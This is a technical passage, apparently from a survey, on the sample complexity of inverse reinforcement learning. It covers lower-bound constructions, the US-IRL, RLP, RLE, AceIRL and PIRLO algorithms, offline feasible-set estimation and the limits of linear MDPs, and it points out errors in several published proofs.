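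r(a₀) ≥ r(a⋆) + (ε′/K) Σₖ vₖgₖ.

To compare two patterns, let the reward be −1 per stage in the final states that v favours and 1 per stage in the others. The sum divided by K is then −m, so r(a⋆) = 1 and r(a₀) = 1 − ε′m satisfy the condition exactly. This kind of reward caused the extra factor of S in the upper bound for US-IRL.

Now suppose the true pattern is w, which differs from v in a fraction f of the places. Where the patterns disagree, a⋆ favours a good final state or neglects a bad one. As a result, a₀ falls short of a⋆ by 2fε′m. To make this reward feasible under w, we can raise r(a₀), lower r(a⋆) and correct the rewards of the final states on which the patterns disagree. If no entry changes by more than t, these adjustments close a gap of at most 2t + fε′mt, so t must be at least

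2fε′m / (2 + fε′m).

A small example has four final states with v = (+, +, −, −) and w = (+, −, +, −), so f = 1/2, and uses ε′ = 0.1 and m = 5. The reward is 0.5 for a₀ and 1 for a⋆. Under v, a⋆ leads to the two bad states with total probability 0.55, which lowers its return by 0.5 over the five remaining stages, so the two actions are equally good. Under w, a⋆ leads to good and bad states equally often, so a₀ falls short by 0.5, and the nearest feasible reward is 0.22 away.

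The published proof uses the simpler bound fε′m/2, which in this example is 0.125.

### A large collection of distinct patterns

The gap is useful only if f isn't too small, but some patterns differ in just two places. The proof therefore needs a packing, which is a large collection of patterns in which every pair differs substantially.

We can choose the signs for the first half of the final states freely and use the second half to balance them, for instance by repeating the first half with every sign reversed. There are 2^(K/2) choices for the first half. We pick patterns one at a time, each time discarding all those that differ from the pick in at most K/16 places of the first half. Each pick eliminates at most (8e)^(K/16) patterns, which is about 2^(0.28K), so we can pick at least 2^(K/5) patterns. With K = 80 final states, that is more than 65,000.

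Every pair in this collection has f of at least 1/16, so the feasible sets are at least ε′m/32 apart. Setting ε′ = 64ε/m makes this 2ε. (The published lemma measures the difference between patterns by adding up |vₖ − wₖ|, which counts each disagreement twice. As stated, it guarantees disagreement in only K/32 places, but its proof gives the K/16 that the argument uses.)

### Fano's inequality and the factor S²

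A PAC algorithm can now identify the pattern of any one triple: run it, and see which pattern's feasible set is closest to the estimated one. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality compares only two possibilities at a time, so it wouldn't show how much harder this becomes when there are thousands of patterns. Fano's inequality does. For M candidates, the average probability of identifying the wrong one is at least

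1 − (D + log 2)/log M,

where D is the average KL divergence of the candidates from a common reference. The reference here is a problem in which a⋆ has no pattern and leads to every final state equally often.

One query to the triple adds at most 2ε′² to D, and this number doesn't depend on K. A sample reveals no more about the pattern when there are more final states, but the pattern contains more signs to learn. Since the error probability can be at most δ, the average number of queries to the triple must be at least

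((1 − δ) log M − log 2) / (2ε′²).

With M = 2^(K/5), this grows in proportion to K. For K = 80, ε′ = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, it is about 2,060 queries. Doubling K to 160 raises it to about 4,250, while lowering δ to 0.0001 raises it by only 1%.

Adding up the queries over triples takes more care than in the first family because there is no single base problem. Each triple has its own pattern, and the comparison for one triple holds the patterns of all the others fixed. Metelli and colleagues therefore average over all assignments of patterns. On average, each of the K(A − 1)L triples needs the number of queries above, so for at least one assignment the total is at least K(A − 1)L times that number. This assignment may depend on the algorithm.

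The total contains two factors of K, which is about half of S. One comes from the number of middle states to query and the other from the number of signs in each pattern. Since 1/ε′² is of order H²/ε², the bound is of order S²AH²/ε² for time-homogeneous problems. The same delayed start as before raises this to S²AH³/ε² for time-inhomogeneous ones.

### The stated conditions

The main theorem requires at least 9 states and a horizon of at least 12. The appendix theorem used to prove the S² part requires at least 16 states and a horizon of at least 131. Both sets of conditions are still in the published version. As written, the paper therefore does not prove the S² part for horizons from 12 to 130.

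The mismatch seems to be left over from the preprint. The divergence bound needs ε′ ≤ 1/2, and the preprint allowed ε to be as large as 1. Setting ε′ = 64ε/(H − L − 2) then requires H − L − 2 to be at least 128, which gives H ≥ 131 when L = 1 and H ≥ 260 when L = H/2. The published version limits ε to at most 1/64, so 64ε is at most 1 and H − L − 2 only has to be at least 2.

The new limit on ε was also necessary because a learner can achieve a distance of 1 without any data, so no lower bound can hold at ε = 1. The main theorem in the preprint had no such limit.

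The time-inhomogeneous case needs one more adjustment. The rewards in the proof stay within range and remain feasible only if ε′m is at most 1 at every stage, including the earliest, where m is largest. If ε′ is the same at every stage and L is H/2, this requires ε to be below about 1/128. Choosing ε′ = 64ε/(H − h⋆) separately for each stage makes ε′m equal to 64ε throughout, so the main theorem's conditions ε ≤ 1/64 and H ≥ 12 are sufficient.

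The condition on S does not affect the rate. The second family needs K to be divisible by 16, so it requires at least 34 states. With fewer than 34 states, S is less than ten times log(1/δ), because log(1/δ) is at least 3.4 when δ ≤ 1/32. The first family alone then gives the full rate up to a constant.

The constants are less reliable than the rates. The preprint's main theorem gives the time-inhomogeneous bound as

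H³SA/(1024ε²) × (½ log(1/δ) + S/5).

The published main theorem gives only the order of growth, but the appendix still has constants of 1/5120 for S²AH³/ε² and 1/2560 for S²AH²/ε². The proof doesn't support either constant. For large S, A and H, its last step gives about 1/2,600,000 and 1/330,000, which are smaller by factors of 512 and 128. For the problem with ten states and a horizon of 20, the preprint's formula gives 134,000 samples. That figure is still a valid lower bound, because the first family alone gives 156,000 with a delay of 6.

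So the upper and lower bounds match only up to logarithmic factors and large constants. When S dominates, the constant in the upper bound is more than 20 million times the constant from the lower-bound proof, before counting logarithmic factors. When log(1/δ) dominates, the ratio is about 2,000. Some of this difference comes from loose steps that would be easy to tighten, such as using a bound of 8ε′² instead of 2ε′².

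### An earlier bound for finding one reward

Metelli and colleagues know of only one earlier lower bound for IRL. Komanduru and Honorio (2021), in *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a learner needs at least on the order of S log S trajectories to find a reward function under which the expert's policy is optimal. They study discounted problems with rewards that depend only on the state. They also assume that some reward, with absolute values that sum to 1, makes the expert's action in every state better than any alternative by at least β.

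Their proof also applies Fano's inequality to a large family of problems, but they build the family geometrically. There are two actions. The expert's action leads to every state with equal probability, and the other action has slightly different probabilities in each problem. In any state, the differences sum to zero across the possible next states, so they lie in a space with S − 1 dimensions.

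Komanduru and Honorio spread points over a sphere in that space, keeping a minimum angle between any two, and take the solid with these points as its corners. Each face of the solid, together with the centre of the sphere, defines a cone, and the cones don't overlap. Each cone has a corresponding problem in which the expert's action is optimal exactly when the reward, after a change of coordinates, lies in that cone. A reward from the middle of a cone is therefore correct only for that cone's problem. With four states, the sphere is an ordinary one, and twelve points at the corners of an icosahedron give 20 triangular faces, and so 20 problems.

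The rate has no ε because a reward in this setting is either right or wrong, and no A because the family has only two actions. The learner here observes trajectories, each of which may contain many transitions, whereas the learner in the 2023 theorem chooses every query. In the analysis, each trajectory is equally likely to start in any state. The bounds of S log S trajectories and H³S²A/ε² queries therefore apply to different problems.

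Finding one feasible reward can also be far easier than estimating the whole set. If rewards may depend on the action, a learner who knows the expert's policy can return the reward that is 0 for the expert's actions and −1 for all others, without sampling the environment. Komanduru and Honorio's problem is hard only because its rewards must depend on the state alone, which rules out this answer.

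The gap between the known bounds is also wider for their problem. Komanduru and Honorio (2019) had already proved, in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, that on the order of S² log(SA) samples are enough to find a suitable reward. This upper bound exceeds the lower bound by roughly a factor of S, and neither result shows which rate is closer to the truth.

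## Learning from trajectories or a fixed dataset

US-IRL and the matching lower bound assume that the learner can query any state. A learner that can only play whole episodes has to reach a state before it can learn anything there, and a learner with a fixed dataset cannot choose where the data come from. Neither can guarantee a small error in every entry of the reward, so theoretical results for these settings use a different measure of error.

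### Why rare states rule out entrywise accuracy

Suppose the agent in the two-action example reaches the state where it makes its choice in only one episode out of a million, whatever it does. Estimating the probability of s₊ after a₀ to within about 0.01 takes some 2,400 visits, or 2.4 billion episodes. If the agent reached that state a tenth as often, it would need ten times as many episodes. So no fixed number of episodes is enough for every problem with the same S, A and H.

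However, an error behind the door hardly matters to an agent that starts in front of it. Lindner and colleagues make this point about any state that is difficult to reach. Zhao and colleagues therefore compare two rewards by the values they give to a policy π, averaged over the states that π visits:

d^π(r, r̂) = max over h of E |V^πₕ(s; r) − V^πₕ(s; r̂)|,

where s is the state that π reaches at stage h in the true environment. Two rewards that differ by 1 in a single entry behind the door are at most a millionth apart in this distance, but 1 apart in the reward distance.

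A stricter version, d^all, takes the largest value of d^π over all policies. If some policy reaches a state at a given stage with probability q, then a distance of ε in d^all limits the error in each reward for that state and stage to 2ε/q. This follows from the Bellman equation, as does the limit of 2ε for Q-values. The limit on the reward error is 4ε when q = 0.5, but it is too large to be useful for the room behind the door. A reward learned this way is therefore less safe to transfer to a new environment, where the door may be open.

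### Comparing reward mappings

The explicit form of the feasible set turns any choice of V and A into a feasible reward. Zhao and colleagues call this function the reward mapping, written ℛ, and make it the target of estimation. The estimated mapping ℛ̂ uses the estimated transition probabilities and expert policy in the same formula. To compare the two, they put the same V and A into both and take the worst case:

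D^π(ℛ, ℛ̂) = max over (V, A) in Θ of d^π(ℛ(V, A), ℛ̂(V, A)).

Here Θ is the set of pairs relevant to the learner, which may include every V and A within the limits. Replacing d^π with d^all gives D^all.

If the estimate in the two-action example is 0.5 instead of 0.6, setting V₂(s₊) = 1 and V₂(s₋) = −1 gives rewards for a₀ that differ by 0.2. All other reward entries agree, so D^π is 0.2 for a policy that plays a₀. If the same difference occurred behind the door, D^π would be 0.0000002.

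The stability proof for the feasible set also kept V and A, but it then had to shrink the new reward to bring it back between −1 and 1. The reward mapping makes this step unnecessary because its outputs may be as large as 3H. (Zhao and colleagues use the same limit on A as Metelli and colleagues, which is too small by a factor of two.)

The Hausdorff distance between two sets of rewards is never larger than the distance between the mappings that produce them, whichever distance one uses for individual rewards. Each reward ℛ(V, A) in one set has a counterpart ℛ̂(V, A) in the other, so the nearest reward in the other set is no further away than this counterpart. The same argument works with the two sets swapped.

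The two distances can differ because the Hausdorff distance ignores which V and A produced a reward. Suppose an action leads to s₊, the learner believes it leads to s₋, and the distance between rewards depends only on this action's reward at the first stage. The true formula subtracts V₂(s₊) and the estimated one subtracts V₂(s₋). Both values have the same range, so this reward takes the same values in both sets, and their Hausdorff distance is zero. But for V₂(s₊) = 1 and V₂(s₋) = 0, the two mappings give rewards that are 1 apart. Zhao and colleagues use a similar example, also with an artificial distance that depends on a single entry, to prove that the mapping distance is strictly stronger.

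### Why the estimate should never be too high

Two rewards can have a small d^π between them and still differ widely on actions that π doesn't take. Suppose there is one decision, the true reward is 0.5 for a₀ and −1 for a₁, and π plays a₀. An estimate that gives 0.5 to a₀ and 1 to a₁ is at distance zero from the true reward, but an agent trained on it would choose a₁ and lose 1.5 in true reward. If the estimate for a₁ were −3 instead, the agent would choose a₀ and lose nothing.

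Zhao and colleagues therefore also require that the estimated reward never exceed the true one in any entry. Let π be optimal for the true reward r, let π̂ be optimal for the estimate r̂, and suppose d^π(r, r̂) is at most ε. Then, at the initial state,

V^π̂(r) ≥ V^π̂(r̂) ≥ V^π(r̂) ≥ V^π(r) − ε.

The first inequality holds because r̂ is never too high, the second because π̂ is optimal for r̂, and the third because the two rewards are close along π's path. The agent therefore loses at most ε. If π and π̂ are only nearly optimal, their shortfalls add to the loss.

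Zhao and colleagues call the one-sided condition necessary, which is true when the guarantee covers only one policy. If d^all is at most ε, the estimate is also close under π̂, so the agent loses at most 2ε even if some entries of the estimate are too high.

### Learning from a fixed dataset

Their algorithm for fixed datasets is RLP (Reward Learning with Pessimism). The dataset consists of K episodes in which some behaviour policy chose the actions. For each state along the way, it also contains either an action drawn from the expert's policy or a label that says whether the expert ever plays the action taken. RLP has three steps:

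1. Estimate the transition probabilities from the observed frequencies, and record which actions the expert has played.
2. For each V and A in Θ, compute a penalty bₕ(s, a) that is large when the data contain few visits to that state, action and stage.
3. Return the mapping that gives the usual formula minus the penalty:

r̂ₕ(s, a) = −Aₕ(s, a) · 1{expert not seen to play a} + Vₕ(s) − Σₛ′ p̂ₕ(s′ | s, a) Vₕ₊₁(s′) − bₕ(s, a).

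After n visits, and leaving out constants and some logarithms, the penalty is about

√(log N · Var(V)/n) + H · log N/n + ε/H,

up to a cap of order H. Var(V) is the estimated variance of V at the next state, so an action whose possible next states all have similar values gets a smaller penalty. N is the covering number, which measures the size of Θ.

With high probability, the penalty is at least as large as the error in the estimated average of V, so this error can't make r̂ too high. Mistakes about the expert can't make it too high either, because if the data miss an action that the expert plays, the formula subtracts A where it shouldn't, which only lowers r̂.

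The guarantee is for a chosen evaluation policy, and it depends on how well the data cover the places that this policy visits. The coverage coefficient C* measures this:

C* = (1/HS) × Σₕ Σₛ,ₐ dₕᵉᵛᵃˡ(s, a) / dₕᵇ(s, a).

The numerator is the probability that the evaluation policy takes a in s at stage h, and the denominator is the same probability for the behaviour policy. The ratio counts as zero for combinations of s, a and h that neither policy visits. If the evaluation policy is deterministic and also generated the data, the remaining ratios are all 1 and there are at most HS of them, so C* is at most 1. If the behaviour policy instead visits each of these combinations a tenth as often as the evaluation policy, C* is at most 10. If it never visits one of them, C* is infinite and the guarantee is vacuous.

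With probability at least 1 − δ, RLP achieves a distance of at most ε and never overestimates a reward, provided that the number of episodes is at least on the order of

H⁴ · S · C* · log N / ε².

This leaves out logarithmic factors and a term that grows only as 1/ε. That term may also depend on how often the expert plays its rarest action.

### How the covering number restores the factor S²

The covering number N is the smallest number of reference functions such that every V in Θ is within ε/H of at least one of them in every state. If this number differs between stages, N is the largest of them. If Θ contains a million choices of V, N is at most a million, so log N is at most 14.

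If Θ contains every V, each reference function consists of S numbers between −H and H. Steps of 2ε/H are fine enough, so there are about H²/ε options for each number and (H²/ε)ˢ reference functions in total. Therefore

log N ≈ S · log(H²/ε).

For 20 states, 10 stages and ε = 0.1, this is about 138. With C* = 1, the rate gives roughly 2.8 billion episodes, ignoring constant factors, compared with 280 million for the million particular choices. In general, learning the mapping for every V takes on the order of H⁴S²C*/ε² episodes. The second factor of S appears for the same reason as in the US-IRL analysis.

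### Episodes from the expert alone

The rate improves to H³ · S · C* · log N / ε² when the evaluation policy is the expert's and the rewards that Θ produces lie between −1 and 1. If the expert is deterministic and all the data come from the expert, C* is at most 1. The expert is optimal for every feasible reward, so by the argument about planning, an agent that trains on the estimate of a feasible reward does almost as well as the expert under that reward.

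This result is close to imitation, though. The dataset contains only the expert's actions, so RLP gives every other action the largest possible penalty. An agent trained on the output avoids those actions whether or not they are bad.

### Learning by playing episodes

A learner that can play its own episodes can collect better data. Zhao and colleagues propose RLE (Reward Learning with Exploration), which first looks for a behaviour policy that covers the visits of all other policies, with a coverage coefficient of order A. For this it uses an algorithm for reward-free exploration, which means exploring an environment well enough to plan for any reward revealed afterwards. RLE then collects episodes with the policy it has found and runs RLP on them. The distance is D^all, and the number of episodes is on the order of

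H⁴ · S · A · log N / ε²,

or H⁴S²A/ε² if Θ contains every V.

An episode has H steps, so this is H⁵S²A/ε² transitions. At ordinary confidence levels, US-IRL needs the same order of queries to estimate rewards accurately enough to guarantee accuracy ε in values. Learning without a generative model therefore doesn't worsen the leading rate, but only because D^all gives little weight to states that are hard to reach.

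The rate also holds only for ε ≤ H⁻⁹(SA)⁻⁶, which is about 4 × 10⁻²¹ for 20 states, 4 actions and 10 stages. At larger ε, the search for a behaviour policy takes most of the episodes. With ε = 0.1, the theorem requires around 10¹⁷ episodes for the search, before constants and logarithms, compared with 10¹⁰ for collecting the data.

Zhao and colleagues also prove lower bounds for both settings, again for every V and A within the limits.

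| Data | Upper bound | Lower bound | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed dataset | H⁴S²C*/ε² | H²SC* · min{S, A}/ε² | H² · S/min{S, A} |
| Own episodes | H⁴S²A/ε² | H³SA · min{S, A}/ε² | H · S/min{S, A} |

If there are at least as many actions as states, min{S, A} equals S and only factors of H remain, but most problems have more states than actions. With 20 states, 4 actions and 10 stages, the ratios are 500 for a fixed dataset and 50 for the learner's own episodes. Zhao and colleagues attribute min{S, A} to technicalities in their hard problems and leave open whether S could replace it. The lower bounds are for algorithms that succeed with probability 2/3, so they don't show how the number of samples needed grows as δ shrinks.

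### What AceIRL guarantees

AceIRL also learns by playing episodes. It guarantees that, for each feasible reward, some estimated reward leads to a policy that loses at most ε from the initial state, and that a similar condition holds for each estimated reward. Lindner and colleagues prove that on the order of H⁵SA/ε² samples are enough, or fewer on problems where the best action in each state is clearly better than the others. Zhao and colleagues include the missing factor of S and state the result as H⁴S²A/ε² episodes, the same rate as for RLE.

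They also give an example of how little the distance behind this guarantee depends on the dynamics. The learner knows the expert's policy, but every action leads to state 1 in the true environment and to state 2 in the estimated one. Suppose an episode starts in state 1 and has two stages. Let V be 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 2, and let every penalty A be zero. At the first stage, the true mapping gives a reward of 1 − 1 = 0 and the estimated one gives 1 − 0 = 1. The rewards at the second stage are the same. In the true environment, every policy therefore earns 1 under the true reward and 2 under the estimated one. AceIRL's distance between the two problems is 0 because the expert policy is right, but their distance in D^all is at least 1.

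The error in this example is harmless for planning because it adds the same amount to every policy's total reward. But the AceIRL distance would also be zero in some cases where the error matters. The distance is computed from policies that are optimal for the estimated reward in the estimated environment, where errors in the dynamics and the reward can cancel out. An agent that trains on the same reward in the real environment has no error in the dynamics to offset the error in the reward.

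### Inner and outer sets when coverage is partial

RLP handles missing data by lowering rewards. Lazzati and colleagues object in *Offline Inverse RL* that this can leave the expert only approximately optimal under the estimated reward, even though a reward of 0 for the expert's actions and −1 for all others always makes the expert exactly optimal. They start by observing that a fixed dataset, even an infinite one, usually can't determine the feasible set. Two environments that differ only in what happens after an action nobody tried produce the same data but can have different feasible sets.

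Lazzati and colleagues therefore estimate two sets, an inner one contained in the feasible set and an outer one containing it. The inner set consists of the rewards that make the expert optimal in every environment consistent with infinite data from the same policies. The outer set consists of the rewards that do so in at least one such environment. For both sets, the expert only has to be optimal from the start of the episode. They prove that no algorithm can learn a larger inner set or a smaller outer set from the same kind of data.

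Suppose the data for the two-action example come only from the expert, who always plays a₀. The observer learns that a₀ leads to s₊ with probability 0.6 but learns nothing about a₁, which could lead to s₊ with any probability from 0 to 1. The table shows how large r₁(a₀) − r₁(a₁) must be for a reward to belong to each set.

| r₂(s₊) | r₂(s₋) | Inner set | Feasible set | Outer set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
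| 1 | −1 | At least 0.8 | At least −0.2 | At least −1.2 |
| −1 | 1 | At least 1.2 | At least 0.2 | At least −0.8 |
| 1 | 1 | At least 0 | At least 0 | At least 0 |

In the top row, a₀ has an average outcome of 0.2 at the second stage. The outcome of a₁ could be as high as 1, so a₀ is certain to be the better choice only if its immediate reward is at least 0.8 higher. More episodes from the expert would not change these numbers.

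The inner set in this table never allows a₁ a higher immediate reward than a₀. Lazzati and colleagues prove that this pattern holds whenever a deterministic expert supplies all the data. In every state the expert visits, each reward in the inner set gives the expert's action at least as much immediate reward as any other action. The observer can therefore never be sure that the expert gave up immediate reward for a better outcome later. They conclude that IRL from such data has the limitations of copying the expert. Data on a₁ remove the restriction on immediate rewards if a₁ has different consequences from a₀.

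The inner set would be even less informative if the expert had to be optimal in every state. If the data never reach at least one state at each stage, then from the second stage on, every reward in that set gives all the expert's actions at a given stage the same amount and gives no other action more.

### Learning the two sets

IRLO, the simpler of the two algorithms, uses estimated probabilities in place of the true ones when defining the two sets, so with finite data its inner set may contain infeasible rewards. Suppose the data now include a₁, and the learner estimates that a₁ leads to s₊ with probability 0.48 when the true probability is 0.5. For r₂(s₊) = 1 and r₂(s₋) = −1, IRLO then accepts rewards with r₁(a₀) − r₁(a₁) as low as −0.24, although the true limit is −0.2.

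PIRLO avoids this by accounting for every environment within the margin of error. If the data show only that the probability for a₁ is between 0.45 and 0.55, the inner set requires at least −0.1 and the outer set at least −0.3. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimated inner set lies inside the feasible set and the estimated outer set contains it, for a dataset of any size. PIRLO can therefore check the output of another IRL algorithm and classify a reward as feasible, infeasible or undecided. An exact check is hard to compute, so PIRLO allows a different environment for each of the two actions it compares. This enlarges the undecided region, but a check then takes only about HS²A log S steps.

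Lazzati and colleagues measure accuracy by the difference between rewards, weighted by how often the behaviour policy visits each entry and divided by the largest entry of either reward. They use separate datasets for the expert and the behaviour policy, and they assume that the behaviour policy sometimes takes the expert's action wherever the expert goes. IRLO then needs at most on the order of

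H⁴SA · log(1/δ) · (log(1/δ) + S) / ε²

episodes from the behaviour policy, plus enough to observe every combination that this policy can reach. The number of expert episodes doesn't depend on ε, because they only have to show which states the expert visits and what the expert does there. If the expert visits some state in one episode out of a thousand, about 3,000 episodes are enough to see it with 95% confidence.

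PIRLO's stronger guarantee adds a term that grows as H⁶/(ρε²), where ρ is the smallest probability with which the behaviour policy visits any combination on the expert's path. With ρ = 0.001, this term is a thousand times larger than at ρ = 1, so one rare state can again determine how many samples are needed. Lazzati and colleagues give no lower bound for either algorithm, and it is unknown whether the dependence on ρ is avoidable. More data of the same kind can shrink the undecided region only to the gap between the true inner and outer sets.

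## The cost of learning the expert's actions when there are many states

The matching bounds for US-IRL assume the expert's policy is known, so they count only the samples needed to learn the transition probabilities. With a few dozen states, learning the policy as well takes few extra samples. With millions of states, learning the policy can be the larger problem. Even in environments with enough structure for ordinary reinforcement learning to succeed, the learner may have to ask the expert about almost every state.

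### An unknown expert in a small environment

A deterministic expert's policy takes only HS queries to learn, or 200 for 20 states and 10 stages.

An expert that sometimes takes different actions in the same state is harder to learn from, because missing one of those actions can move the feasible set by the full distance of 1. This error stays at its maximum until the action appears in the data and then disappears, while errors in the transition probabilities shrink gradually as data accumulate.

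If the expert takes an action with probability q, the learner fails to see it in n queries with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. No fixed n makes this probability small for every q. In an appendix, Metelli and colleagues (2023) therefore assume that the expert takes each action either never or with probability at least π_min, and that the learner knows π_min. Without such a minimum the problem is not learnable, because the learner can never rule out that the expert takes some action too rarely for it to have appeared in the samples.

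Suppose π_min is 0.01 and the expert has one such rare action in each of the 200 combinations of state and stage. The probability of missing at least one of them is at most 200 × 0.99ⁿ. Keeping this below δ = 0.05 requires

n ≥ log(200/0.05) / log(1/0.99),

which is about 830 queries per combination, or 165,000 in total.

Metelli and colleagues prove that any PAC algorithm needs on average at least

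(SH/8) × log(1/δ) / log(1/(1 − π_min))

expert queries on some problem, even if it already knows the transition probabilities. For small π_min the denominator is close to π_min, so an expert whose rarest action is half as common takes twice as many queries. The accuracy ε does not appear, because any guarantee below 1/2 already requires the learner to find every action.

The proof resembles the one with a hidden action. In the base problem, the expert always plays a₀. Each alternative differs at one state and stage, where the expert plays another action a⋆ with probability π_min. All actions there have the same effect on the next state, so only the immediate rewards matter. Feasible rewards must satisfy r(a₀) ≥ r(a⋆) in the base problem and r(a₀) = r(a⋆) in the alternative. As in the two-action example with a rarely played action, the two feasible sets are 1 apart. Each query at the state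 and stage where the problems differ adds log(1/(1 − π_min)) to the KL divergence between them. By the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, at least log(1/(4δ)) / log(1/(1 − π_min)) queries are therefore needed at each state and stage where the expert might play a⋆, or about 160 in the example.

An extended version of US-IRL matches this bound up to logarithmic factors. With four actions, its guarantee allows about 506,000 expert queries for the example. This is three times the direct calculation because the guarantee covers every action and every possible stopping time. (The published stopping rule has an inequality the wrong way round, so that the penalty for not knowing the policy appears after enough queries instead of before.)

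Both totals are far smaller than the 19 billion queries that US-IRL makes to learn the transition probabilities in the same example. Each of those queries also returns an expert action, so the learner sees about 94 million expert actions in each state at each stage. That is enough to reveal an action the expert plays once in ten million times.

Recorded trajectories also have to cover everything the expert does. Lazzati and Metelli need the exact set of states and actions that a deterministic expert uses in a problem with no final stage. They show that trajectories of S steps are long enough, where S is the number of states, because removing the loops from a longer path leaves one that visits no state twice. This length is modest with 20 states, but it grows to a billion steps with a billion states.

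### Linear MDPs

State spaces of that size are common. A controller that reads 30 on/off sensors has 2³⁰ possible states, which is more than a billion. Ordinary reinforcement learning has the same difficulty, and theorists often deal with it by assuming a linear MDP. In a linear MDP, a known feature map φ describes each state and action by d numbers, and both the transitions and the rewards are linear in those numbers:

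pₕ(s′ | s, a) = φ(s, a) · μₕ(s′)

rₕ(s, a) = φ(s, a) · θₕ

The dot means multiplying corresponding entries and adding the results. The learner knows φ but not μₕ or θₕ. The function μₕ gives d numbers for each next state, and θₕ is a vector of d reward weights. The usual definition also limits the length of φ(s, a) to 1 and the length of θₕ to √d.

If d = 2 and an action has features (0.7, 0.3), the next state might come from one fixed distribution with probability 0.7 and from another with probability 0.3. Every other state-action pair mixes the same two distributions in its own proportions, so data from one state help predict transitions in the others. *Optimal Data Acquisition for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that tabular MDPs are the special case in which each state-action pair has its own feature. In that case d = SA, and the assumption does not reduce the number of samples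 needed.

The values are linear in φ(s, a) too. The average of Vₕ₊₁ after taking a in s is the dot product of φ(s, a) and Σₛ′ μₕ(s′)Vₕ₊₁(s′), and this sum is a list of d numbers that doesn't depend on s or a. So for every policy, Qₕ(s, a) equals φ(s, a) · wₕ for some list of weights wₕ, and a learner needs only d numbers per stage to plan.

The number of samples might therefore depend on d and not on S, as it does in much of ordinary reinforcement learning. *A Computationally Efficient Algorithm for Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Linear MDPs* (Hong and Tewari, 2025) even gives an algorithm whose computing time does not depend on the number of states, in a setting where episodes never end.

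### How one state can change the whole set

The feasible set does not allow the same saving. In *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, Lazzati and colleagues prove that any PAC algorithm for linear MDPs needs on the order of S expert samples, even if the expert is deterministic and the learner may query it in any state. Their error measure is also lenient, since it averages the difference between two rewards over the states that a policy visits and takes the worst policy.

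Their proof needs only one stage, two actions and one feature. The episode starts in any of S states with equal probability. The feature is 1 for action a₀ and 0 for action a₁, so a₀ earns θ in every state and a₁ earns nothing. There are two possible experts:

- The consistent expert plays a₀ in every state. This is optimal when θ ≥ 0.
- The inconsistent expert plays a₀ in every state except one, s̄, where it plays a₁. The choice in s̄ requires θ ≤ 0 and the other choices require θ ≥ 0, so θ must be 0.

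The consistent expert's feasible set includes θ = 1, and the inconsistent expert's set contains only the zero reward. The distance between the two sets is 1, and a learner that has not queried s̄ cannot determine which is correct.

A short calculation shows how many queries this takes. Suppose the learner makes at most m queries and guarantees an error below 1/2. If s̄ is equally likely to be any state, the learner finds it with probability at most m/S. Until then the data look exactly like the consistent expert's. Given such data, the learner may return anything other than the consistent expert's set with probability at most δ, or it would fail too often on that expert. Its chance of being right about the inconsistent expert is therefore at most m/S + δ. This has to be at least 1 − δ, so

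m ≥ (1 − 2δ)S.

With a million states and δ = 0.05, the learner needs at least 900,000 queries to estimate a reward with a single unknown number.

Averaging over states handled rare states when each state had its own reward, because a mistake about a rare state affected only that state. Averaging doesn't help here because θ sets the reward for a₀ in every state at once. If s̄ forces θ to be 0, θ is 0 in the other 999,999 states as well.

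### Why linear structure does not reveal the expert's action

The linear MDP assumption restricts the transitions and rewards but not how an expert breaks ties, so the expert's action in an unqueried state remains unknown. The features imply that a₀ has the same effect in every state, so an expert who preferred one action to the other would make the same choice everywhere. An expert whose choices vary between states is therefore optimal only if it is indifferent between the two actions, and an indifferent expert can break ties differently in every state.

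The theorem therefore relies on an expert with no preference between the two actions, though the expert may still have other preferences. We can add one more state and a second feature that is 1 only for a₀ in that state, and let both experts play a₀ there. The inconsistent expert may then have a strong preference about the second feature, but the two feasible sets are still 1 apart because of the first.

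A more practical objection is that the inconsistent expert is nearly optimal for θ = 1. Its mistake in s̄ loses one unit of reward in one episode out of a million, or a millionth of a unit per episode on average. The feasible set still excludes θ = 1 because it contains only rewards for which the expert is exactly optimal.

### When zero is the only feasible reward

A single state can change the feasible set especially sharply when the rewards have to be linear. Lazzati and colleagues illustrate this with two states and an expert who plays a₀ in both. If the feature is 1 for a₀ and 0 for a₁ in both states, every weight θ from 0 to 1 is feasible. Swapping the two values in the second state only leaves the zero reward as the sole feasible one, because the first state still requires θ ≥ 0 while the second now requires θ ≤ 0.

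In general, the expert's action must have the highest value φ(s, a) · wₕ in every state it visits. If aᴱ is the expert's action in s, this means that

wₕ · (φ(s, aᴱ) − φ(s, a)) ≥ 0 for every visited state s and every other action a.

If these conditions force wₕ to be zero at every stage, the only feasible linear reward is zero.

The expert's action has to be compared with the other actions within each state. The published proposition instead pools the features across states, and concludes that only the zero reward is feasible if no hyperplane separates the features of all the expert's actions from those of all the other actions. This is not quite right. Suppose the expert's action a₀ and another action a₁ have features 0.5 and 0.4 in one state and 0.2 and 0.1 in another. With θ = 1, a₀ is better in both states, so a nonzero reward is feasible even though no threshold separates 0.5 and 0.2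 from 0.4 and 0.1. The theorem about S expert samples doesn't depend on this proposition.

A standard counting formula shows that with one stage, 20 states, two actions and five features in general position, only about 1% of deterministic policies are optimal for some nonzero linear reward. If we pick one of those policies at random and change its action in one random state, only the zero reward remains about 60% of the time, and more than 99% of the time with 1,000 states. A learner that estimates the expert's policy correctly in all but one state may therefore be left with only the zero reward, which explains nothing about the expert's behaviour.

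### Imperfect experts and other kinds of structure

In *Reward Compatibility* (2025), Lazzati and colleagues show that the impossibility result holds for any metric between sets. They use S + 1 problems, one with the consistent expert and one for each possible location of s̄. The two feasible sets are different, so they are some distance c > 0 apart under any metric, and an algorithm that works at every accuracy must work for ε < c/2. They conclude that it needs at least S queries. This is slightly more than (1 − 2δ)S because their definition also requires the algorithm to work for every δ, however small.

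The result extends to experts who are not quite optimal. Suppose the learner knows only that the expert's expected total reward is at most U below the best possible, with U < 1. In the same example, the consistent expert's set contains every θ from −U to 1. If SU is at least 1, the inconsistent expert's set contains every θ from −US/(S − 1) to 1. The theorem again gives a minimum of S queries because the two sets differ.

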